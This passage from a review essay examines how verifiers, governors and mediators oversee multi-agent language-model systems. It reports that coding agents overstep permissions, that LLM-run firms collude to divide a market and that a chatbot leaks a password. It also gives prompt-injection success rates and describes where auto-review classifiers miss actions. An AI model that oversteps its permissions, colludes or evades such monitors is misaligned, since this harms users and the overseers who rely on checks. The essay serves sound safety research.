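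False alarms also affect whether people keep using a verifier. OpenAI uses an automatic reviewer to check finished code, and chose to have it find somewhat fewer bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. The company reasoned that developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy.

### Generating again until enough checkers approve

Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, propose Repeated Checking with Regeneration, which uses a panel to check final outputs. A model generates an answer, and *n* checkers vote on it. The checkers share one model and one prompt, but they can disagree because their responses are randomly sampled. If at least *k* approve, the system releases the answer. Otherwise, it discards the answer and generates a new one without showing the generator any criticism.

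Let *b* be the share of generated answers that are bad, and let *P*(bad) and *P*(good) be the chances that a bad or a good answer gets at least *k* approvals. The share of released answers that are bad is then:

failure rate = *b* × *P*(bad) / (*b* × *P*(bad) + (1 − *b*) × *P*(good))

A single checker can be quite poor as long as it approves good answers more often than bad ones, because voting among several checkers magnifies the difference. The drawbacks are extra checks and discarded answers.

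Watts and Sokol tried this on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer, and the model then answered wrongly in 62 of 100 trials. Individual checkers approved 73% of its right answers and 21% of its wrong ones. With six checkers, 15.6% of 1,000 released answers were wrong, and the cost per answer was 6.6 times that of an unchecked one. In the second task, a user tried to trick a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5 into revealing a password, and succeeded in 11 of 50 trials. Six checkers reduced the failure rate from 22% to 3.2%. They rejected 137 answers, only one of which was acceptable.

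The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but this seems to be an error, because its formulas produce the predicted failure rates of 15.5% and 2.2% only with a threshold of three. A threshold of four would give a failure rate of about 3.7% on the mathematics problem and use almost nine times as much compute as an unchecked answer.

Watts and Sokol also estimate that the failure rate could fall to one in a trillion at 109 times the unchecked cost on the mathematics task and 160 times on the password task. They extrapolate from 50 checks on each of 50 to 100 sampled answers, with one prompt per task. The calculation also requires that some safe answer has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. If the generator produces a kind of bad answer once in a million attempts and every checker approves it, adding checkers can't reduce the failure rate below about one in a million.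 A sample of 100 answers would almost certainly not include that kind of answer. The measured reductions are substantial, but they don't justify relying on the method for extremely low failure rates.

### Checking hundreds of written rules

An agent may have to follow far more rules than a panel could check one by one. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* estimates that over 2,000 distinct rules applied to MyCity, New York City's official chatbot. Putting them all in the agent's instructions isn't a good solution. In an earlier benchmark the paper cites, models followed over 90% of instructions when given one, but under 60% when given six.

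The study's verifier, VFM, is a language model with 4 billion parameters that takes each rule as a yes/no question. It processes the conversation and the agent's proposed output once, stores the result and reuses it for every question. The verdict on a rule doesn't depend on which other rules are in the list. VFM outputs probabilities for yes, no and not applicable instead of writing out its answers, which makes it fast enough to use before the agent acts. On one H100, a data-centre processor, it checked 1,000 questions against about 4,000 tokens of text in 1.81 seconds. After fine-tuning, it outperformed GPT-5.4 on a synthetic benchmark with 52 questions derived from five regulations.

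A fast verifier can still raise too many false alarms. If VFM wrongly answered "no" to 1% of questions and any "no" blocked the output, 52 questions would block 41% of sound outputs and 1,000 would block nearly all of them, assuming independent errors. A long list of rules is therefore better suited to flagging outputs for review than to blocking them automatically. The study also tests this use, with VFM passing doubtful cases to a larger model along with the rules they seem to break.

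Language models produced all the labels used to train VFM. In the researchers' audit of 69 items, the labels matched the human majority on 88.4%. VFM also depends on someone turning each rule into questions that can be answered from the record. "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" works, but "Does this response comply with all relevant SEC regulations?" is too broad. If the questions leave out part of a rule, VFM will not check that part.

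Another limitation is that "not applicable" covers two different situations. VFM would give this answer when checking whether the customer agreed to a flight change if there was no flight change, or if the record didn't show whether the customer agreed. A system could safely ignore the rule in the first situation but should probably ask a human in the second.

### Whether wrong verification causes failure

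Some researchers see poor verification as a major reason why agents fail. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, applied the MAST failure categories to agents that diagnose faults in cloud software. These were single agents checking their own work, with no separate verifier. "Incorrect verification" separated failed runs from successful ones more clearly than any other category:

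| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

By comparison, Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so repetition is a weak predictor of failure.

Part of the gap follows from the definition. A run counts as incorrect verification if the agent approves erroneous output, so any run in which the agent declares a wrong diagnosis complete gets the label. A successful run ends with the right diagnosis, so it gets the label only if the agent approved an error earlier. An agent that approved everything it produced and failed only when its data were incomplete would get the label in every failed run and in few successful ones, even though the missing data caused all its failures.

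Jha and colleagues provide evidence that missing information was a large part of the problem. The agents often didn't look at the component that had caused the fault, or didn't fetch the evidence that would have identified it. They seldom ignored relevant evidence once they had it. A better verifier might have stopped them from submitting a wrong diagnosis, but finding the right one would have required further investigation.

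To show cause, an experiment would have to change only the verification. Cemri and colleagues came closer to this when they added checks to existing teams, and their gains were mixed. Jha and colleagues instead built a new system in which ordinary software directs the search and the model judges one component at a time. The share of root causes that GPT-5.1 found in most of its runs rose from 11.4% to 88.6%, but the new system also changed how the agent explores and revises its beliefs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of verification. The association is good evidence that agents often fail to notice their own wrong answers, but we can't reliably estimate from it how many failures a verifier would prevent.

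### Error rates of reviewers in coding products

Automatic reviewers in coding products face real users and real mistakes. The transcript classifier in Claude Code works in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and the model then reasons at length about whatever the filter flagged. Both stages have to reject an action to block it, which reduces false alarms but adds misses, as Anthropic's figures show:

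| Stage | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an "overeager" action, the agent tries to help but does more than the user allowed, such as deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up. The 17% is the most informative figure because it comes from real sessions, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused at the time or someone flagged later. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing, and those may be harder for the classifier to catch as well.

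In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier flagged the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Training the classifier to recognise more dangerous commands would not fix this kind of error.

How often a block is right also depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a classifier that caught 83% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of the rest would be right in about 17% of its blocks. This may be tolerable in Claude Code, where a wrong block usually means only that the agent has to try again.

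Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. During a coding study, researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command for each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. The experiment is good evidence that people approve prompts without reading them, but the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs. The comparison also includes only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

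The same post reports that among sessions already flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A language model graded the harm. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, separately tested auto mode with synthetic cases designed to get past it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier, partly by giving it more information about the environment.

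Auto mode did much worse in an outside test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* It missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped across 128 deliberately ambiguous permission scenarios. Many of the risky actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. A product's miss rate can therefore be far higher than its classifier's. Ambiguous scenarios are harder than typical use, so 81% is not an estimate of the everyday miss rate.

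OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent decides whether to allow it. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of such requests in a sample from its own staff, and that 99.93% of all actions went ahead. These figures imply that about 8% of actions reach the reviewer.

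The 99.1% measures how often the reviewer agreed with users, because the sample consisted of requests that users had approved. Users approve nearly everything (97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic), so the sample may include dangerous requests that were approved without much scrutiny. The remaining 0.9% is therefore not necessarily the reviewer's false-alarm rate, since some of those rejections could be correct. Some of its approvals could also be mistakes.

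To measure misses, OpenAI used synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections, and scored 96.1% on a test called MonitoringBench. The 9.7% of overeager actions that it missed can't be compared with the 17% for Claude Code, because the Claude Code figure comes from real cases.

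Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran both products on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, the products run on different models, and with the safeguards off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The test shows that the Claude models were much harder to hijack in these scenarios, but not which company has the better reviewer. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

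## Governors, who set and enforce the rules

A verifier that judges one action at a time can miss a violation that takes several actions, such as upgrading a basic economy ticket in order to change the flight. A governor holds standing rules for all the agents and can track what they do over time.

### Blocking, penalising and changing the rules

Researchers who study rules in multi-agent systems distinguish three kinds of governance. *Regimentation* makes a forbidden act impossible. *Enforcement* leaves the act possible but detects and penalises it. *Rule revision*, or meta-governance, changes the rules in response to failures.

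The airline could regiment its ban on changing basic economy flights by rewriting the booking tool to refuse such changes. It could enforce the ban by checking the records every night and suspending the booking agent's access after a third violation. If the records showed agents using the upgrade loophole, the airline could revise the rule to cover tickets that started as basic economy.

Regimentation prevents the harm, but someone has to define the forbidden act exactly, and the control has to intercept every way of doing it. Enforcement can also deal with patterns of conduct, but it doesn't prevent the first violations, and it needs penalties that change what agents do. Fines deter people who want to keep their money, but a language model has no use for money. Unless someone retrains the model, a fine can affect it only through text, such as an instruction to maximise profit followed by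 a report that profit has fallen. Suspension works regardless of how the model responds to penalties, because it stops the agent from acting.

### Governors before language models

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered how mobile robots with different programmers could share a building. A single programmer for all the robots would have to revise the code whenever one joined or left. If the robots negotiated or appealed to a central controller whenever they got in each other's way, they might have to do so at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a *social law*, a restriction that designers choose in advance and every programmer follows. For example, if all robots keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without a controller.

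They proved what such laws can guarantee on a square grid. Under the simplest law, every robot moves constantly along a fixed loop that passes through every square. Robots never collide and always reach their destinations, but on a 10 × 10 grid a robot may need 99 moves to reach the square directly behind it. A second law, for robots that can sense their neighbours, adds a network of one-way roads with priority rules and lets robots take much more direct routes. Finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

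These guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys the law, because nothing detects or stops a robot that breaks it. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged this gap and noted that it may be irrational for agents with different designers to follow some laws.

*Electronic institutions* are designed for agents that may break the rules. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) describe AMELI, software that runs such institutions for agents written by different people, some of which may be selfish or fraudulent. The institution divides activity into *scenes*, each with its own roles and a protocol that determines which messages are valid at each point. In the example market, traders meet in one scene, where a manager matches those interested in the same goods, and then move to another scene for an auction. All messages between agents go through AMELI, which passes on only those that fit the protocol. It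 also records each agent's outstanding obligations.

In AMELI, "governor" has a narrow meaning. Each agent has its own governor, which checks that agent's messages against the current state of the institution and forwards the valid ones. This governor doesn't write the rules or oversee the other agents. AMELI as a whole is closer to a governor of the whole group of agents.

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an *ethical governor* for armed military robots. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the robot's decision to fire and the weapon, and checks the proposed strike against constraints taken from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if no constraint forbids it and at least one obliges it to act. This is regimentation of a single robot. The governor depends on the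 robot's perception, so even with correct rules it may allow a strike on a civilian whom the robot has misidentified as a combatant.

Recent designs for language-model agents extend regimentation to sequences of actions. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) define a policy as a fixed function that estimates how likely the next action is to break a rule. Its inputs are the agent's identity, its actions so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation. Instructions in a prompt only make some actions more or less likely, without evaluating what the agent does. Ordinary access control evaluates each action but ignores earlier ones, so it would allow both the upgrade and the flight change. A policy like the one Kaptein and colleagues propose could block the flight change because the ticket was basic economy an hour earlier. Using such a policy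 still requires choosing a probability threshold for blocking actions, and the paper lists calibrating these risks as an open problem. For robots and other embodied agents, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes a governance layer that can also monitor an action in progress, interrupt it, start a rollback or ask a human.

Even a policy that considers an agent's whole history can miss a violation that depends on how several agents behave together. In an auction like AMELI's, for example, two bidders could collude using only valid bids.

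### How Institutional AI works

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied this kind of collusion in a simulated market with two firms, each run by a language model. The firms sell the same two products. In each round, each firm chooses how many units of each to make, up to 100 in total, and a product's price falls as the firms' combined output rises. Economists call this a Cournot market. The firms can't message each other, but each sees the quantities, prices, profits and market shares of the last 30 rounds and keeps notes for itself.

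The experiment is modelled on one by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which each product's price was $100 minus $0.50 for every unit of it the two firms made. One firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. If each firm maximizes its own profit given the other's output, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about $1,444 per round. If the firms collude by dividing the market, each can make 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. Prices then rise from about $63 to $70, and each firm earns $1,800 per round, about $356 more, at its customers' expense. Every quantity the firms choose is still allowed.

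Institutional AI tries to make this unprofitable, using a public file and two ordinary programs:

1. **The governance graph.** Before the first round, the system publishes a file that lists the states a firm can be in (active, warning, fined, suspended or credited), the permitted moves between them, and the penalties. Nobody can change the file during the run.
2. **The Oracle.** After each round, this program searches the public market data for four signs of collusion. These are firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. If the data cross fixed thresholds, the Oracle opens a case.
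3. **The Controller.** Rules in the public file turn the case into a request, such as moving a firm from "active" to "warning". The Controller checks that the graph permits the move, applies the penalty and records it in a permanent log. A warning costs nothing. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't produce anything for a fixed number of rounds.
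4. **The notice.** In the next round, each firm's prompt includes its status, any penalties, the other firm's status and advice on regaining good standing. Firms can earn credits for good conduct, and these reduce later penalties.

Suspension is regimentation, because it forces output to zero. The other penalties leave the firm free to choose its quantities. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for these penalties to deter collusion:

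*p* × *S* ≥ extra profit from collusion

Here *p* is the chance that the system detects and penalises the collusion, and *S* is the expected loss if it does. Suppose a firm that earns $1,800 by colluding risks a fine of 35% of that, or $630. In a single round, collusion stops paying once the chance of a fine reaches 56%. If the fine is 100%, a 20% chance is enough.

### The market experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions: no governance, a written prohibition and Institutional AI. The written prohibition was a fixed text in each firm's prompt that banned collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices. They paired each of three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with itself and with each of the others. Each condition had 15 runs of each of the six pairings, or 90 runs in total.

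The study grades collusion by how far the firms have divided the market. *Concentration* is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms share it equally and 1 if one firm has it all. *Specialisation* is the standard deviation of a firm's output across its products, divided by the mean. It is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts of both. The tier depends on how far these measures exceed their values in a competitive market:

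| Tier | Excess over competitive level | No governance | Written prohibition | Institutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | Any excess below tier 2 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2, moderate | Specialisation over 25% or concentration over 15% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| 3, strong | Over 75% or over 50%, or both over 50% and 30% | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4, severe | Over 150% or over 80%, or both over 100% and 50% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
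| Mean tier | | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Institutional AI lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition did not lower it reliably. The mean fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini, and with 15 runs each, chance may explain part of both changes.

The study's most cautious test, which treats each configuration as one observation, gives p = 0.031 for Institutional AI against either alternative, the lowest value possible with six pairs. The configurations share three models, so they aren't fully independent. Even so, the fall in severe collusion from 50% to 5.6% is too large to dismiss as chance.

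Over the 90 governed runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 runs had at least one penalty. So the published threat of fines did not keep most firms within the rules. About a quarter of governed runs still ended in strong or severe collusion.

The study's measure of success can miss some collusion. Suppose each firm made 30 units of each product. With Lin and colleagues' costs and demand, prices would be $70, as high as when the firms divide the market completely, and each firm would earn $1,500, more than under competition. But because the firms would share each product equally, the study would grade the run as tier 0, "no evidence" of collusion. This extreme case didn't occur, since no run reached tier 0, but firms could have moved part of the way towards it. The Oracle looks for similar outputs and might catch some such cases, but they don't affect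 the final grade.

The experiment shows that firms divided the market less, but not how much customers gained. Prices would help to show that, but the results cover only concentration, specialisation and profit. Mean total profit fell from 79,829 without governance to 66,815 with Institutional AI, though fines account for some of the fall.

The thresholds also tolerate some collusion. One condition for relief from penalties is a concentration of at most 0.65. With the costs above, the competitive level is about 0.54, so a firm could meet this condition with concentration 21% above that level, which the study grades as moderate collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds and that their two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors. They recommend tests with more firms and with direct communication.

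The researchers were testing their own framework. They chose its settings by trying several versions in the same market, then fixed the design and collected new runs for the results. The new runs make it less likely that the chosen version just got lucky. But the researchers had still fitted the institution to this market, and they describe no similar effort to improve the written prohibition, so a different prohibition might have done better.

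### Whether the fines or the notices changed behaviour

Besides fines, firms under Institutional AI received a notice in their prompts every round. The published examples of these notices advise firms to "Diversify across commodities; avoid durable market division/specialisation." A firm that follows this advice will lower its collusion tier, whether or not fines affect its behavior.

The written prohibition also banned specialisation, so the advice alone may not explain the difference. But the prohibition was the same in every round, while the notices reported how the firm was doing. For example, one notice put a firm under review until round 11, with relief after one more clean round. Firms also learned each other's status from the notices, which might have helped them change course together.

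The study lacks two conditions that would help to separate these effects. In one, firms would receive the same notices, but the system wouldn't deduct the fines from their profits. In the other, the system would deduct fines without giving advice. The paper mentions tests that varied how prominent the fines were, which served to choose the settings, but it doesn't report their results.

Whether the advice or the fines had more effect matters for using the system elsewhere. If the advice did, the Controller was acting largely as a critic, and a simpler system that only sent notices might do nearly as well, though not with agents that ignore advice. If the fines did, the system should also restrain those agents, as long as they pursue profit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues favour the second explanation, arguing that prohibitions fail under pressure to maximise profit, while penalties change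 which strategy is best. Their results fit that explanation but establish only that the whole system worked better than one fixed prohibition.

### Norms that agents make for themselves

Agents can also write and enforce rules without a separate governor. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shared lake where agents fish. If they catch too many fish, the stock collapses, and if they catch too few, they starve. They don't know the formula for how the stock regrows, so they have to learn from results.

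In each round, the agents decide how hard to fish and may punish another agent at some loss to themselves. They see how some of the others have done. Each agent then proposes a rule for the group, they all vote, and the winning rule goes into everyone's prompt for the next round. The agents themselves judge who has broken it. A run ends when the fish stock collapses, an agent starves, or 50 rounds have passed.

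Gupta and colleagues removed parts of this process to find out which ones helped. These are the average survival times across DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B:

| What agents had | Rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Voted rule and information about others' success | About 23 |
| Voted rule only | 27.1 |
| Information about others' success only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

The first figure is calculated from the other three and the study's overall average of 20.98, assuming that average weights all four versions equally. A shared rule seems to have helped, but when agents had the rule, seeing how others fared may have made things worse. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents imitate those who do well in the short term, who may be overfishing.

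The benefit varied by model. With only the voted rule, GPT-4o groups survived 16.7 rounds, about the same as the average for groups with neither aid, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3. Agents can also agree on a rule and follow it even though the rule is wrong. The study compared seven models in lakes where fish grew back quickly or slowly. When growth was slow, groups of smaller models collapsed early whether their starting instructions were selfish or altruistic. When growth was fast, some altruistic groups of smaller models caught too little and starved.

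Differences between the two settings may explain why these norms worked when written rules did little in the market experiment. In the lake, agents could revise the rule every round and punish each other, and restraint could help everyone survive. In the market, firms had to give up profit to obey the prohibition, for the sake of customers who weren't taking part. Self-made norms may work better when the agents who make them are also harmed by bad conduct. If two colluding firms could vote for a norm, they might well choose one that divides the market between them.

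The study doesn't show how much punishment contributed, because the language-model agents could punish in all four versions. In a separate simulation with simple programmed agents, cooperation broke down faster after the researchers switched punishment off.

### Who changes the rules

The fishing agents revise their rule themselves. When agents' misconduct harms other people, it is safer to have someone else revise the rules. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes an architecture that separates revising the rules from both doing the work and enforcing the rules. In one example, a hospital assistant drafts replies to patients. A component called the Safety Oracle scores each draft for safety and estimates how uncertain that score is. The system also measures how well past audits have covered similar cases. An enforcement layer then allows the reply, blocks it or sends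 it for review. If the score is too uncertain or audit coverage is too low, the reply isn't sent.

Other roles look for mistakes and change the system. A red team searches for unsafe replies that the Oracle would pass. A verification team checks these replies against the hospital's norms, and a triage team decides which problems to fix first. A refinement team prepares a correction. People or agents can fill any of these roles. Each update has a signature and a version number, so the hospital can introduce it gradually and undo it if it causes new errors.

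This makes it possible to fix a safety problem without retraining the assistant, and to find out which version of the rules blocked a reply. Malomgré and Simoens show that the software can run in two scenarios, but acknowledge that they don't yet have empirical evidence for all the uses they propose. The design also can't guarantee that a revision is an improvement, because the verification team may approve a faulty change if the hospital's norms leave out a danger.

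Rules can also be learned from records of agents' past runs. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes one such method, Multi-Agent Constitutional Learning. The method may find rules that no human would think of, but rare dangers may be missing from the records.

### Where to place the governor

One component can govern the whole collective, or each agent can check itself. Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee, in *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, compared these arrangements on 50 reading-comprehension questions. One agent classified the question, a second retrieved information and answered, and a third summarised the answer. In the central version, one check examined the final output. In the distributed version, each agent checked its own output and could try again if it failed. The hybrid version used extra checks only when confidence in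 the retrieved information was low. A language model scored the results from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Central | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Task completion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Answer relevancy | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Transparency | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Seconds per question | 22.0 | 102.4 | 20.9 |

The distributed version took almost five times as long as the central one, and its answers were about as good. It scored higher on transparency, which measures how clearly agents explain their reasoning and tool use. A clear explanation can help someone investigate a failure, but it doesn't prove that the agent followed the rules. The other differences are small, and the study gives no margins of error for them.

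Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee conclude that placement affects safety, but they didn't measure safety directly. Their questions gave agents no harmful action to attempt and no reason to break a rule. They also didn't disable any agent or check, so they didn't test their claims that the distributed version tolerates faults better or that the failure of a central controller can bring down the whole system. Their checks judged the quality of outputs, so they functioned as verifiers. The experiment shows that repeated checking is slow, but it gives little guidance on where to put a governor that has to stop misconduct.

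For some rules, the information a governor needs determines where it should be placed. A filter attached to the booking agent can block a forbidden flight change because that agent's request contains the relevant ticket. But a filter attached to one firm's agent can't detect that two firms are dividing a market unless it also has access to the other firm's output. Institutional AI therefore needs a central view of the market, at least for detection.

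### Whether a fixed program can be a governor agent

AMELI, Arkin's ethical governor and both programs in Institutional AI apply fixed rules without a language model. They are governors because they can permit, forbid or penalise conduct. They are not agents if an agent has to be a language model that runs in a loop and takes actions, but older research often used "agent" more broadly. Shoham and Tennenholtz applied it to any planner or actor in a shared environment, without giving it a precise technical meaning. Whether the Controller is a "governor agent" therefore depends on the definition of "agent".

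A harder case is the program in Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, which its author calls a governor. It aims to keep a single chatbot calm when users insult or flatter it. A small language model reads each message and estimates its emotional intensity, from 0 to 1, and its valence, from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly). The program receives these two numbers and a measure of repetition. It tracks the chatbot's "arousal", which rises with hostility and otherwise decays:

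provocation = intensity × max(0, −valence)

new arousal = old arousal + gain × provocation − decay

The program keeps arousal within fixed limits. When arousal is high, or a single message is hostile enough, it adds an instruction to respond to the evidence and not mirror the hostility. It also lowers the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is.

This program is a governor in the engineering sense, like the one on a steam engine, because it measures a quantity and pushes it back towards a target. However, it doesn't govern a collective, and it can't forbid a reply or penalise the chatbot. Its instruction is closer to a critic's advice, since the chatbot may ignore it. Only the temperature limit takes effect regardless of what the chatbot does. Counting Gubernaut as evidence that governors make collectives safer would be misleading.

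The tests used four models as chatbots and the same four as judges. In 13 of the 16 combinations, the judges rated the regulated chatbot significantly calmer than one with a plain prompt. As in the market experiment, the comparison doesn't isolate the governor's contribution, because it didn't include a chatbot with a fixed instruction to stay calm. Sharma left that test for later work.

Sharma emphasises that the Gubernaut program never reads text, so an attacker can't give it hidden instructions. But it relies on scores from a language model that does read text, and if that model scores a hostile message as friendly, the chatbot's arousal won't rise. The Oracle in Institutional AI avoids this problem because output and market shares are already numbers. A governor that is a language model, like the manager agent that Anthropic put in charge of its shopkeeping agent, can apply rules that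 need interpretation, but other agents may be able to persuade it to make exceptions.

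## Mediators, who settle matters between agents

A mediator can settle a matter only if the agents accept its proposal or choose to let it act for them, whereas a governor can impose rules on agents that would otherwise ignore them.

### Two kinds of mediator

Suppose the refunds agent at the booking desk thinks the airline owes a customer $200, and the booking agent thinks it owes her nothing. A *settlement mediator*, which is a mediator in the everyday sense, would hear both sides and propose a settlement that either agent could reject.

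Game theorists also use "mediator" for a third party that acts on behalf of the agents that ask it to, while the other agents act for themselves. This *delegation mediator* has a plan that specifies what it will do for each possible group of delegators. In the version discussed here, every agent can read the plan before deciding whether to delegate. Monderer and Tennenholtz introduced the formal definition in 2009. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) restates it, defining a mediator by the messages that each agent may send it and a joint strategy for every group of agents that might send one.

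A delegation mediator acts for its clients, while a settlement mediator can only make recommendations. Some mediators in game theory have the same limit, such as those in *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015), which suggest actions that players don't have to take. A recommendation can help agents that already want to coordinate, such as two drivers who need to choose different routes, but it can't bind an agent that would do better by ignoring it.

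### How delegation solves the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two airlines each use an agent to decide whether to hold a flight for the other's late passengers. The agents decide once, at the same time. Each airline starts with 1 point. An airline that holds its flight loses 1 point and gives the other airline 2. If both hold (cooperate), each ends up with 2 points. If neither does (both defect), each ends up with 1. If only one holds, it ends up with 0 and the other with 3.

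This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting earns an agent 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Two agents that maximise their own points therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 2 by cooperating. A mediator that recommends cooperation doesn't change these payoffs, so both agents should still defect.

A delegation mediator can publish this plan: if both agents delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one delegates, it defects for that one. Each agent now has three choices, with these payoffs for the agent that is choosing:

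| Choice | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects | Other agent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the first two columns, delegating and defecting have the same payoffs, because the mediator defects for an agent that delegates alone. In the last column, where the other agent also delegates, delegating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. Delegating therefore never yields less than defecting.

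Both agents delegating is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither can gain by changing only its own choice. An agent that switched to defecting would get 1 instead of 2, and one that switched to cooperating without the mediator would get 0. The mediator makes cooperation stable but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. An agent that expects the other to defect gets 1 whether it defects or delegates.

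The mediator must not cooperate on behalf of a lone delegator. If it did, the other agent could defect and get 3, so delegating would be no better than cooperating directly. The agents must also be unable to take back control after they delegate.

With more than two agents, a group might gain by leaving the mediator together even if no agent would gain by leaving alone. Monderer and Tennenholtz mainly studied equilibria in which no group can gain this way. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents, which makes these equilibria hard to find by machine learning.

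### How CoopEval tested mediation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether language models can use such a mediator, and compared it with other ways of supporting cooperation. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma above and three other games:

- **Public Goods.** Three players each keep 1 point or put it in a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own contribution.
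- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two players each pick a number from 2 to 5. If they match, both get that many points. Otherwise, both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who picked it and minus 2 for the other. Each player wants to pick slightly less than the other, which leads both down to 2.
- **Trust Game.** One player decides whether to invest more with a second player, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns or keep them.

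The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, gave the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1, and ran every combination of models three times.

For mediation, each agent first proposed a plan that specified one action for each possible number of delegators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a plan might be "defect if one agent delegates, cooperate if two do". The agents then chose a plan by *approval voting*, in which each agent can approve as many proposals as it likes. The plan with the most approvals won, and ties were broken at random. Finally, each agent played the game by either delegating or choosing its own action.

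Contracts followed the same steps, except that agents proposed payments for each action. For example, a contract could require an agent that defects to pay the other agent 2 points. A contract took effect only if everyone signed. In the repetition condition, agents played the same partners again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In the reputation conditions, they met new partners and saw a record of those partners' earlier games.

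The winning mediator was just a short table of actions that ordinary software carried out. The language models were its designers and clients.

### Cooperation with and without a mediator

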